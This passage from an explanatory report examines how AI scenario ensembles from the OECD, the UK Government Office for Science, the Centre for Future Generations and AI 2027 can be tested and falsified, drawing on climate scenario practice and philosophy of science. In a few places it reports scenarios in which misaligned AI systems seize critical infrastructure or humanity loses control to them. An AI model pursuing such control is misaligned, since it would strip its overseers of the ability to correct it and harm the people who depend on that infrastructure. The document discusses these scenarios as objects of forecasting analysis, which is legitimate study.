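# Testing and falsifying scenario ensembles of future AI development

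## What a scenario ensemble is, and the ones that exist for AI

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, offered as plausible rather than as a prediction. A scenario ensemble is a set of scenarios meant to be used together, and the differences between them represent what nobody yet knows. Military strategists and oil companies made scenarios a planning tool in the decades after the Second World War, and climate researchers have worked with ensembles since about 1990. Ensembles for artificial intelligence are newer, and the British government, the OECD and a European think tank have each published one since 2025. Their main use is to test policy. An official asks how a plan would fare in each scenario and revises it where it fails.

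### Terms, with one example

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives four estimates of the length of software task that the best AI system in mid-2030 will be able to finish with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The estimate is 4 hours if AI progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues at its recent rate, and more than a month if it accelerates.

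The four futures behind these answers are the members of an ensemble. The envelope of a quantity is the range from its lowest value among the members to its highest. Here the envelope starts at 4 hours and has no upper limit, because the highest value is given only as "more than a month". A later measurement can therefore fall outside the envelope only if it is below 4 hours.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable it is, that somebody can score afterwards. For example, "There is a 60% chance that the figure will exceed 24 days" is a forecast, and a person who makes many such statements at 60% should be right about six times in ten. "24 days, if progress continues" is not a forecast in this sense, because it ties the number to a condition without stating how likely the condition is.

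Scenario writers claim that their scenarios are plausible, meaning compatible with present theory and evidence. This is a weaker claim than one about probability. The probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1, so anyone who adds a fifth outcome with some probability must take that probability from the other four. Adding a plausible future, however, does not make the existing ones less plausible. Plausibility also does not rank futures. Someone can call 4 hours and 24 days both plausible while privately thinking the second is ten times as likely, and the reader cannot tell.

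### The climate precedent

Most experience with scenario ensembles comes from climate research. Future warming depends on greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on a century of population growth, technology and politics that nobody can forecast. Climate scientists therefore run their models on several emission scenarios. Other researchers produce these scenarios with integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and climate. A modelling team enters assumptions about population, income and the cost of technologies such as solar panels, and often a climate target. The model then calculates a mix of energy sources and land uses that meets demand, commonly at the lowest cost, and the resulting emissions. Changing the assumptions produces another scenario, and two teams with the same assumptions can still get different emissions because their models differ.

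In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios it had commissioned in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report grouped them into four families, each with its own storyline, and deliberately assigned no probabilities to them. The IPCC then stopped commissioning scenarios and left the work to researchers, who selected four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) from the existing literature and published them in 2011. Each is named for the approximate extra heating of the planet in 2100, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. The RCPs came without a common set of stories about the societies behind them. The Shared Socio-economic Pathways (SSPs), largely completed by 2017, supplied five such stories, ranging from a turn to sustainability to rapid growth on fossil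 fuels, with figures for population and income. Researchers have since combined these stories with heating levels. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines the fossil-fuel story with 8.5 watts per square metre. It succeeded RCP8.5, which became the most disputed scenario in the field.

Besides these designed sets, the IPCC collects large numbers of scenarios that modelling teams produced for their own purposes. Such a collection is an ensemble of opportunity, meaning that it contains whatever scenarios were available rather than a sample chosen by design.

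### The time horizon

The AI ensembles rest more on expert judgement and on trends in measured ability than on models of this kind. The most important trend for testing them is in the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. The example above uses the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

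Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, which ran from one second to 16 hours. They then ran each AI model on the same tasks, around eight times on each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

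p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, b says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. At t = h the chance is one half. For the 80% horizon one solves p(t) = 0.8, which gives h divided by 4^(1/b).

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Hobbs and colleagues give a time horizon of 217 minutes at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at 80%, a factor of about eight. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A factor of eight is three doublings, so on the seven-month trend AI systems reach a given task length at 80% about 21 months after they reach it at 50%. A scenario that refers to "tasks that take a person a day" without giving a success rate therefore leaves the timing ambiguous by nearly two years.

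People often overlook two facts about the horizon. It measures how long a task takes a human, so a system with a 4-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes, or may fail at it slowly. It is also based on tasks from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to self-driving, computer use and other areas, though METR calls the data for many of them less robust. The doubling times that Hobbs and colleagues take from that work range from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving.

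METR also revises how it measures time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks. The estimates changed, though the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals, so anyone comparing them with a scenario has to say which version they used.

### Three ensembles

The OECD's ensemble, published in February 2026 on evidence up to October 2025, has four classes of scenario. Hobbs and colleagues describe each class in prose, list reasons for and against its plausibility, and score it on nine indicators of ability, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. In the class where progress stalls, the scores stay there until 2030. In the class where it accelerates, seven indicators reach 5 and the two for physical work reach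 4. Each class also has two variants with different profiles of abilities, such as "Digital-Only AI" or "Forgetful AI", which handles multi-step tasks but struggles to retain what it learns.

As one supporting input, the authors extrapolated time horizons. For software tasks at 50% success the rules and results are these:

| Member | Rule for the time horizon | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | plateau at twice the current value | 4 hours |
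| Progress Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | one doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | over 1 month |

The table's days and months count 24 hours of work per day. The starting value is 137 minutes, and eight doublings over 56 months bring it to 35,072 minutes, which is 24 days only on that count. The paper's month, 43,830 minutes, is a calendar month counted the same way. A person on a 40-hour week would need about fourteen weeks for the "24 days" and more than four months for the "month". A tester who read them as eight-hour working days would set the threshold at a third of the correct value. The starting value was also out of date when the paper came out. The same annex lists 217 minutes for GPT-5, and a plateau at twice that would be about 7 hours, not 4.

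Under the acceleration rule, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, after which the formula has no finite value. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". They would expect the scenario in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%. They also stop extrapolating once the measure reaches one month, because they think it stops being useful beyond that.

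They assign no probabilities to their scenarios, and they write that the scenarios are not "collectively exhaustive". They count a scenario as plausible if the evidence is not enough to discount it. Their consultation with experts still gives some information about likelihood. The experts' expectations for 2030 matched the levels of ability in Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all of the experts considered a wide range plausible.

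The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates a set that the office drew up in 2023. Experts and officials built its five scenarios by combining six uncertainties: capability, distribution of and access to AI models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates in "Take-Off", where misaligned systems (ones whose goals differ from what their developers intended) have gained control of critical infrastructure by 2030. Scenarios with the same rate of progress differ in what society does with it. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most harms and few jobs disappear, while in Open Frontier, freely available models spread both economic opportunity and the means of attack.

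The document does not cover how likely the scenarios are. The office also states that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that the real future will contain elements of each or pass from one to another. Because the scenarios overlap, there may be no single answer to which one happened, and their probabilities need not add up to 1. The scenarios also leave out any policy intervention by the British government, so that officials can test interventions against them. They therefore assume that the government will not intervene, which is almost certainly false.

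The office is less precise about task lengths than the OECD. In its scenarios, AI systems complete software and similar tasks that would take an experienced person days if progress slows, and a month or longer if progress continues. If progress takes off, they pursue goals over any span of time. The office attaches no success rate to these lengths. It warns that METR's data are a signal about structured, checkable work such as software engineering and do not measure messier work or the pace of adoption. Its document disclaims prediction but also includes the finding that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". Its capability scale assumes this increase, since even the lowest score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The OECD's lowest scenario is a plateau at about the level of 2025. The two ensembles therefore disagree about what is plausible, and this disagreement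 does not depend on probabilities.

The third ensemble, *The future of AI*, is older. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published it in July 2025, with a content cutoff of April 2025. Its five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, differ in whether automated research drives rapid gains and whether one dominant actor or several control the technology. Each has two endings. In Plateau, a company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In the ending "A bright winter", the run disappoints and investment collapses, but cheap, modest AI still spreads. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and a rival openly releases a comparable model. A research collective then breaches that model's safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions that circulate online.

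The narratives carry dates, and some of the building blocks have thresholds that an outsider could check. Automated AI research, for example, requires AI agents that can speed up all of AI research and development at least threefold. The scenarios also include numbers, such as the annual growth in computing power of the largest training run, which starts at 2.5 times in Plateau and 3.5 times in Take-off and then tapers. But CFG advises readers to focus on the differences between scenarios rather than on any single value. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, to keep attention on the decisions that lead to each future.

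CFG is also the one that names climate scenarios as a model, listing the IPCC's SSPs among its inspirations alongside the oil company Shell's energy scenarios. It follows the SSPs in setting a technology within wider patterns of governance and inequality. Hobbs and colleagues say they used trend analysis, horizon scanning and similar strategic foresight techniques, and the Government Office for Science used its own handbook on futures methods.

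These ensembles come from three publishers but are not fully independent. Hobbs and Docherty, the OECD paper's first two authors, contributed individually to CFG's scenarios, and Hobbs was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British ones. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to produce the British set, and the OECD interviewed one of the institute's staff as an expert. Agreement among the sets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

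### A single detailed scenario: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, tells one story of the arrival of superhuman AI, with dates and numbers, and splits into two outcomes only towards the end. It does not belong to an ensemble of this sort. Members and collaborators of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it, drawing on more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which hundreds of people had played out the coming years. They open by predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They are more careful about timing, calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

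Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail. They knew that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are valuable to think through even when each is unlikely. Each uncertain claim added to a story lowers the chance that the whole story is right. If a story makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing will tend to overestimate how likely the whole story is.

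Lifland also said that the overall timeline was close to the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when the writing began. His median was the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, so AI 2027 has a probabilistic forecast at its core, at least about pace, which the three ensembles lack. Because its numbers are dated, people have since been able to grade it.

### Why testing an ensemble is a problem

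An ensemble without probabilities looks impossible to refute. If the 50% horizon in mid-2030 is 2 days, Progress Slows was the right scenario, and if it is 24 days, Progress Continues was. If it is 9 days, the future combined elements of both, as the Government Office for Science has said it would. Even an outcome that resembles none of the scenarios doesn't refute the ensemble, because the list was never called exhaustive.

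Yet people act on these sets. The Government Office for Science hopes that its five scenarios will serve as a shared baseline for thinking about AI across the British government, and it recommends that departments test proposed policies against all five. The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted them for its own use. It took advanced AI as given, because it saw the strategic question for health care as how the country deploys and governs the technology. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier. That may well have been sensible, but a health plan that works in those three futures is safe only if the actual future is similar enough to them. The assumption that it will be can prove false even though nobody assigned it a probability.

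## Working out which claims of an ensemble can be refuted

People who publish a scenario ensemble make several claims at once, and an event can count against one of them and leave the others untouched. A tester therefore starts by taking the ensemble apart. Most of what its authors assert, or its users assume, is one of these five kinds of claim:

| Claim | AI example | What would count against it |
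|---|---|---|
| Possibility: this future could happen | AI systems could match people on most mental abilities by 2030 | Evidence that it contradicts itself or known facts, but not its failure to happen |
| Envelope: the future lies between the lowest and the highest member | In mid-2030 a car will drive itself for between 3 hours and 1 day before a person has to step in | A measurement outside the range |
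| Cause: these drivers bring about these outcomes | The pace of AI and the skills of workers decide what happens to jobs | Countries or periods in which the drivers differ and the outcomes do not |
| Conditional: if X, then Y | If reasoning training keeps growing tenfold a year, it will use up the available computing power in about 2026 | X happens and Y does not |
| Probability: this is how likely it is | There is a 60% chance that the software time horizon will exceed 24 days in mid-2030 | Many such statements, with events happening far more or less often than stated |

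Reasoning training teaches a model to work through problems in steps. The driving and computing examples come from the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues. The jobs example comes from the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025), which derives four scenarios for 2030 from those two drivers. The 60% figure is invented because none of the three AI ensembles includes probabilities.

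Authors usually state only the possibility claim outright. The other claims may be implicit in the narrative or in features that every scenario shares. Pierre Wack, a scenario planner at Shell, called such features "pre-determined elements". Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, repeat his example that after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, a planner knows the effects will reach Benares days later. A feature shared by all scenarios works as a forecast, even in a document that disclaims prediction. For example, the Government Office for Science considers it clear that AI "will have a profound impact by 2030". This claim would be refuted if AI had changed little by 2030, but someone would first have to define how much impact counts as profound.

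### Why non-occurrence does not refute a possibility

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper showed that statements of the form "there is a ..." cannot be refuted the way general laws can. No search can refute "there is a perpetual-motion machine somewhere", because the machine may be in a place the searchers missed. Finding one machine would prove that statement and refute the law "there is no perpetual-motion machine", which no amount of searching can prove.

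The claim "AI systems could match people by 2030" has a date, but reaching the end of 2030 without such systems would not refute it. The claim means only that at least one possible course of events from today leads to such systems by then. We can observe only the course that happens, and that doesn't rule out the others, just as rolling a three doesn't show that a die has no six. If "could" were replaced with "will", the end of 2030 would show whether the claim was true.

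Evidence about what a scenario requires can still refute the claim that it is possible. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, drawing about 6 gigawatts. A scenario that needed a hundred times that computing power, on the same hardware and over the same training time, would draw about 600 gigawatts, more than the 477 the whole United States uses on average. To keep the scenario, its author would have to explain where the extra efficiency comes from. The dispute over whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible concerns evidence of this sort.

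Calling a future impossible is riskier than calling it possible, because its occurrence would refute the claim. Lists of the scenarios that authors considered and rejected are therefore among the most testable things they can publish, but they rarely publish them.

### How an envelope becomes empty

National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity system, published energy scenarios every year without probabilities. In 2014 its outlook manager said that they "collectively define an envelope within which the true future lies" (quoted in Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, *The Scenario Culture*, 2019). This claim can be refuted, since one observed value above the highest scenario or below the lowest would prove it wrong.

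How much the claim is worth depends on how much it excludes. Suppose a well-informed outsider gives a probability c, in advance, to the outcome landing inside the envelope. If the authors' claim is true, it lands inside for certain. An outcome inside therefore favours the authors over the outsider by a factor of 1/c. With c = 0.5 that factor is 2, which is worth having. With c = 0.98 it is 1.02, and the authors have passed a test that almost nobody could fail. Authors who widen their envelope make it safer and less informative at the same time. (A run of measurements allows statistical tests of coverage, but these meet the same problem.)

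The OECD's scenarios range from no progress to superhuman ability, so only a decline could refute that range on its nine indicators of ability. In the lowest scenario, all nine stay at their late-2024 scores. In the superintelligence variant, seven go beyond the top of the scale and the two physical ones reach it. The ranges for the software time horizon and for five of the other six kinds of task also have no upper limit. The lower limit on the software horizon is hard to violate, because the best system's horizon hardly ever falls. Once any system has passed 4 hours on software tasks, no ordinary measurement can land below the lowest member.

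Hobbs and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed their scenarios form an envelope. They write that the plausible range "includes" both a plateau and systems that broadly surpass people, which means only that each outcome is possible, and they call their list incomplete. They also allow for mixed paths, such as rapid progress to 2027 and then a plateau. However, they advise policymakers to consider the full range of possible trajectories, and an official who treats the four scenarios as that full range is relying on an envelope.

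The paper excludes some outcomes, though a tester has to look for them. Driving is the only task with both a lower and an upper limit, 3 hours and 1 day. Far more outcomes are excluded by the combinations of scores. If each indicator can take any whole-number level from its 2024 score up to 5, there are 3^4 × 4^5 = 82,944 possible profiles, and the four scenarios and their eight variants describe only twelve of them. The main scenarios assume that the relative rates of progress in different abilities stay roughly as they are. If robots reached human level while language ability didn't improve, the outcome would resemble none of the scenarios, even though every score would be within its range.

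### Causes and conditions

Herman Kahn, who pioneered scenario analysis, did not think scenarios should be judged by their accuracy. In a passage that Farber and Lakhtakia quote, he replied to critics that a scenario is not a predictive device and that even an unrealistic one can help a discussion. But he and Anthony Wiener also said that the purpose of scenarios is to focus attention on causal processes and decision points. If that is their purpose, their claims about causes should be correct even when the story is invented.

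*The shining* (Virmajoki, 2026), a paper on the philosophy of futures studies, describes a widely accepted account of what such claims mean: a factor explains an outcome if intervening on the factor would change the outcome. To test the World Economic Forum's two drivers, one could compare countries that have the same AI systems but train workers differently. If jobs fared alike in all of them, the second driver would have little effect. One country's history could not show this, because many other things change along with the driver.

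Causal claims can also become impossible to test when a scenario is compatible with opposite conditions. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario may result from a drastic fall in investment, but it may also occur despite high investment if the obstacles are technical. Investment levels therefore give no indication of whether the scenario is coming about.

Conditional claims are easier to isolate. *Formalizing Scenario Analysis* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002) defines a scenario as a set of assumptions and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Every claim in such a scenario has the form "if these assumptions hold, then ...", so a critic can check whether a conclusion follows without waiting for events. Listing the assumptions helps, and CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* does this for each of its scenarios.

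### Why a match does not verify a model

Many scenarios rest on models or trends, and their authors may point to a good match with past data. The standard warning against relying on such matches is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). The paper is about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which government agencies wanted to use for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste.

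To verify a model is to show that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argue that this is possible only in a closed system, one whose components have been established independently and are known to be correct. Mathematical proofs meet this condition, but a model of an aquifer does not, because nobody has measured the rock everywhere and the measurements themselves depend on assumptions. A successful prediction does not verify the model either, because several models can produce the same result. Treating the prediction as proof is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. For example, someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so finding them at home does not prove that it is raining.

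The OECD's rules for the time horizon illustrate this. If the first doubling takes seven months, the second is complete after 14 months in Progress Continues, 13.3 months in Progress Accelerates and 16.1 months in Progress Slows. A measurement at that point can hardly distinguish the first two scenarios. The eighth doubling is complete after 56, 40 and 167 months respectively, but by then the decisions that depended on the scenarios will have been made years earlier.

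Errors in a scenario's inputs can also cancel out. The OECD's extrapolation starts from 137 minutes, although GPT-5 had already reached 217. If the correct start was 217 minutes and the true doubling time was 7.6 months instead of 7, the horizon would still reach 24 days on schedule, and Progress Continues would look right even though both of its inputs were wrong.

Validation is a weaker notion than verification. Oreskes and colleagues would call a model valid if it has no detectable flaws and is consistent with itself, and they object to agencies that use the word for a model that reflects the real world. Observations can confirm a model, which means making it more probable, and they do this better when they are numerous and varied. The paper also describes a common mistake in testing models. Modellers adjust a model to half of their data and "verify" it on the other half. When the second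 half does not fit, they adjust the model again and treat the result as verified, even though the test failed. Authors who redraw an ensemble every year to fit the latest data risk making the same mistake.

Not all modellers accept these limits. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that ecologists variously called validation essential, impossible, or possible only in the sense of showing that a model is invalid. *Ground-water models* (1993) takes the last view, citing Popper, and adds that the public understands "validated" to mean "correct". Virmajoki considers falsifiability too general a criterion for understanding how fields of research work. That may be right about whether futures studies is a science, but a tester asks the narrower question of whether some observation could count against a particular claim.

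### Possibilism

Some philosophers conclude that scientists should report only what is possible when nobody can justify probabilities. Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have developed this view, called possibilism, for climate science. On their view, an ensemble is useful if it shows that some outcomes are possible or rules others out.

Working out which claims can be refuted requires deciding who has to prove what. Under a strict rule, a future counts as possible only after someone has shown that it fits present knowledge, which leaves out dangers that nobody has analysed yet. Under a loose rule, a future counts as possible until someone has shown that it does not fit, which admits almost anything a writer can describe. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, treats this as a dilemma and recommends a finer vocabulary than the single word "possible". In practice, a tester can keep a separate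 list for futures that somebody has described but nobody has yet shown to be possible or impossible.

Hobbs and colleagues use the loose rule. Against Progress Stalls, they note that further scaling will probably bring at least some improvement. Against Progress Accelerates, they cite a randomised trial in which coding assistants did not make expert software engineers more productive. Neither point rules out its scenario, so both stay. Under the strict rule, the superintelligence variant would go on the undecided list, because it would probably need large gains in efficiency that nobody has shown to be attainable. The choice of rule also matters for policy because, according to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility rather than a far-fetched fantasy.

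The word "possible" has a second ambiguity, between epistemic and real possibility. In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav proposes that a statement is epistemically possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how things basically are. Because knowledge changes, a scenario can be epistemically possible in 2026 and impossible in 2028 without its authors having made a mistake, so a tester has to judge it by what people knew when it came out. Katzav separates this from real possibility, which concerns the world itself. Anyone who called a future really possible when it never was made a mistake, however good their evidence.

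Possibilists can also make mistakes. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) lists underestimating the full range of uncertainty and neglecting relevant possibilities, as well as the opposite mistake of putting numbers on uncertainties without justification. In *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, Corey Dethier grants that possibilism may suit some cases but denies that it can replace probabilities in general, partly because it conflicts with practices that have served climate scientists well. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, defends the original arguments for possibilism but concedes that a poor definition of possibility can undermine them.

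That debate is about physical climate models. AI scenarios have no comparable body of physics behind them, which weakens the case for precise probabilities but also gives possibilists much less basis for ruling out futures.

One attempt to combine the two approaches treats possibility as an upper limit on probability. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) contrasts a coin that a statistician has flipped a hundred times with a match between two obscure teams that have never met. A forecaster might give even odds for both, but only the coin's odds come from evidence, and possibility values can record that difference. They would also make possibility claims testable over many cases, because events with a possibility of at most 10% should not happen a third of the time. Hazard forecasters have many cases to test against, but an AI ensemble for 2030 has only one.

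### The dispute over probabilities

Soon after the IPCC published its 40 scenarios without probabilities, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in a commentary in *Nature* (2001) that policymakers cannot judge how serious a threat is without some idea of its likelihood, and that if experts do not estimate it, users who know less will guess. In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith added that people overestimate how likely a detailed story is and neglect the alternatives that nobody wrote down, so a handful of storylines makes them overconfident.

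Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, answered Schneider in the same journal. They argued that probability in the natural sciences is based on repeated measurement, whereas emissions depend on what societies will choose, so any probability assigned to them would be an opinion that readers might mistake for a finding.

Wheatcroft and colleagues give more technical reasons for caution. A set of probabilities makes sense only if the scenarios cover every outcome, and most ensembles do not. The probability that an electricity price will follow exactly the path drawn in a scenario is also practically zero. Authors can partly solve these problems by defining each scenario as a range instead of a single path, and by adding a catch-all scenario for every future not on the list. They still have to estimate how likely the catch-all is.

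On the other side, authors who refuse to give probabilities do not escape them. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that leaving out a scenario because it is unlikely is already a judgement about likelihood. They make the point about least worst regret, a method that National Grid recommended because it needs no probabilities. The regret of a decision in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best decision for that scenario, and the planner picks the decision whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government is choosing between a small and a large inspectorate for AI, with these invented costs in millions:

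| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small inspectorate | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| Large inspectorate | 40 | 40 | 50 |

With only the first two scenarios, the largest regret is 20 for the small inspectorate and 30 for the large one, so minimizing the largest regret means choosing the small one. Adding take-off raises the small inspectorate's largest regret to 150, so the large one becomes the choice. Whoever includes take-off therefore determines the choice, whether its probability is 30% or one in a million.

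A planner who put slow progress at 70%, fast progress at 29% and take-off at 1% would choose the small inspectorate, with an expected cost of 26 million against 40 million. If slow progress stays at 70%, the large inspectorate becomes cheaper only when take-off is more likely than about 12%. The planner therefore only needs to judge whether take-off is more or less likely than that, which many experts who would refuse to give a figure could do. Critics of unweighted scenarios are right about decisions like this one, but their argument is weaker when officials use scenarios to look for flaws in a plan, because a flaw can be worth fixing before anyone knows how likely it is to matter.

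Authors can also rank their scenarios, as Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest, or weight them. McBurney and Parsons give each scenario a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights need not add up to 1. A weight may stand for likelihood, cost or importance, so a tester has to check that it stands for likelihood before scoring it as a probability.

### Three obstacles to a fair test

Even a refutable claim can survive a failed test if its defenders blame another assumption. Suppose that in mid-2030 a car drives for three days without help, well beyond the OECD's 1 day. The OECD may have assumed the wrong pace of progress, but its range also depends on a starting value of 93 minutes, a doubling time of 20 months and data from Tesla's driver-assistance system, which may not represent other cars. Defenders can give up any one of these and keep the rest. Philosophers call this problem the Duhem-Quine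 thesis, and Oreskes and colleagues note that there is often no simple way to tell which assumption failed. It helps to agree in advance on an observable, meaning a quantity or event with a rule for reading it. Here the rule would specify the car, the roads and what counts as help. Authors can also state beforehand which assumption they would give up first.

Another obstacle is that the condition in a conditional claim may never come about. In *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep racing against China or to slow down after signs that the AI systems are misaligned. Humanity loses control in one branch and probably keeps it in the other. The real world can follow at most one of these branches, so the claim about the other can never be tested directly. The British scenarios have this problem throughout, because they assume that the British government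 does not intervene. In elementary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, but an author deserves no credit for a claim that is true only for this reason. Critics can still test such claims indirectly by looking at any cases where part of the condition holds, such as a company that did slow down, and by examining the reasoning that leads from X to Y.

Finally, a warning can change the outcome it describes. A government that reads about a disaster may prevent it, and the scenario then looks like a false alarm. A scenario about a race may also persuade people to race. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the IPCC's scenarios have no probabilities. Governments set up the IPCC, and their response to the scenarios affects how likely each one is.

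A tester who records whether anyone acted on a warning can better judge what the absence of a disaster shows. Suppose an author puts the chance of a disaster at 80% if nobody acts, a sceptic puts it at 10%, and both agree that action would cut the risk by nine tenths. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the sceptic gave this outcome a probability of 90% and the author 20%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by 4.5 to 1. If people do act and no disaster follows, the figures are 99% and 92%, and the evidence barely favours the sceptic. "It didn't happen" is therefore a much weaker objection to a warning that people heeded than to one that everyone ignored. An author who credits action for the absence of a disaster still has to point to a specific action and show that it was large enough to matter.

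### The cost of detail

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If it makes ten independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are right is only 11% (0.8^10). The chance is the same when the claims depend on one another, provided that each is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have come true. A writer who judged every step perfectly would still see the whole story fail about nine times in ten, so its failure is weak evidence about the writer's judgement.

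Grading the details separately is more informative. If they are independent, the same writer has an 88% chance of getting at least seven of the ten right. In a story where each step depends on the last, however, grading may have to stop early, because if the third detail fails, the seven after it describe a situation that never arose.

In his interview on AXRP, Eli Lifland accepted this drawback but gave several reasons for writing a concrete story. He said that many people had warned that AI systems might take over, but few had worked out what that would look like, and a concrete story lets others say which step they disagree with. For *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors tried to choose the likeliest option on large questions such as timing and misalignment, and filled in details they knew were improbable. They had to give their AI systems some goal, for example, and Lifland recalled putting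 the chance of the one they picked at perhaps 10% or 20%.

Lifland also explained why a story made of the most likely events can be unrealistic. Suppose there is a 3% chance of some drastic event every month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will include no such events, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. A realistic story should therefore contain some individually improbable events. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few of them, although each one gives critics something to attack.

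Detail also makes a scenario hard to correct. Lifland said that the team could easily adjust the computing power figures, but that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. By the time they published, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved somewhat later than the story's. Anyone who grades *AI 2027* as a forecast should therefore check what its authors believed when it was published as well as what the story says.

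Detail is an advantage in testing possibility claims, because writing a future out step by step can expose contradictions that a vague description would hide. The team tried to write an ending in which humanity slows down for much longer than a few months and things go well, but according to Lifland they could not produce one that seemed realistic. That is some evidence against such a future, though it may only show what a small group of writers found hard to imagine.

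## Checking each scenario before it is admitted

Vetting means checking a scenario before it enters an ensemble. Testers usually start with the quickest check, which is whether the scenario agrees with what has already happened. They then check whether its model can reproduce the past, whether its parts are consistent with each other, and whether the world could change as fast as the scenario requires. Climate researchers have quantified several of these checks, while writers of AI scenarios have relied mostly on expert judgement.

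### Agreement with the recent record

For its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), published in 2022, the IPCC held an open call for scenarios that lasted 22 months and brought in 2,266 with global coverage. The IPCC passed 1,686 of them, about three quarters, and 1,202 of these contained enough data for a classification by warming. Kikstra (2022), in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*, gives eight ranges that the vetters used and the number of scenarios outside each:

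| Quantity | Reference value | Allowed range | Scenarios outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CO2 emissions, 2019 | 44,251 Mt | ±40% | 23 |
| CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, 2019 | 37,646 Mt | ±20% | 55 |
| Methane emissions, 2019 | 379 Mt | ±20% | 139 |
| Change in fossil and industrial CO2, 2010–2020 | none | 0 to +50% | 74 |
| Carbon capture and storage from energy, 2020 | none | 0 to 250 Mt | 77 |
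| Primary energy, 2020 | 578 EJ | ±20% | 73 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.77 EJ | ±30% | 266 |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.51 EJ | ±50% | 377 |

Mt stands for a million tonnes and EJ for an exajoule, or 10^18 joules. Primary energy is energy before anyone converts it into electricity or fuel.

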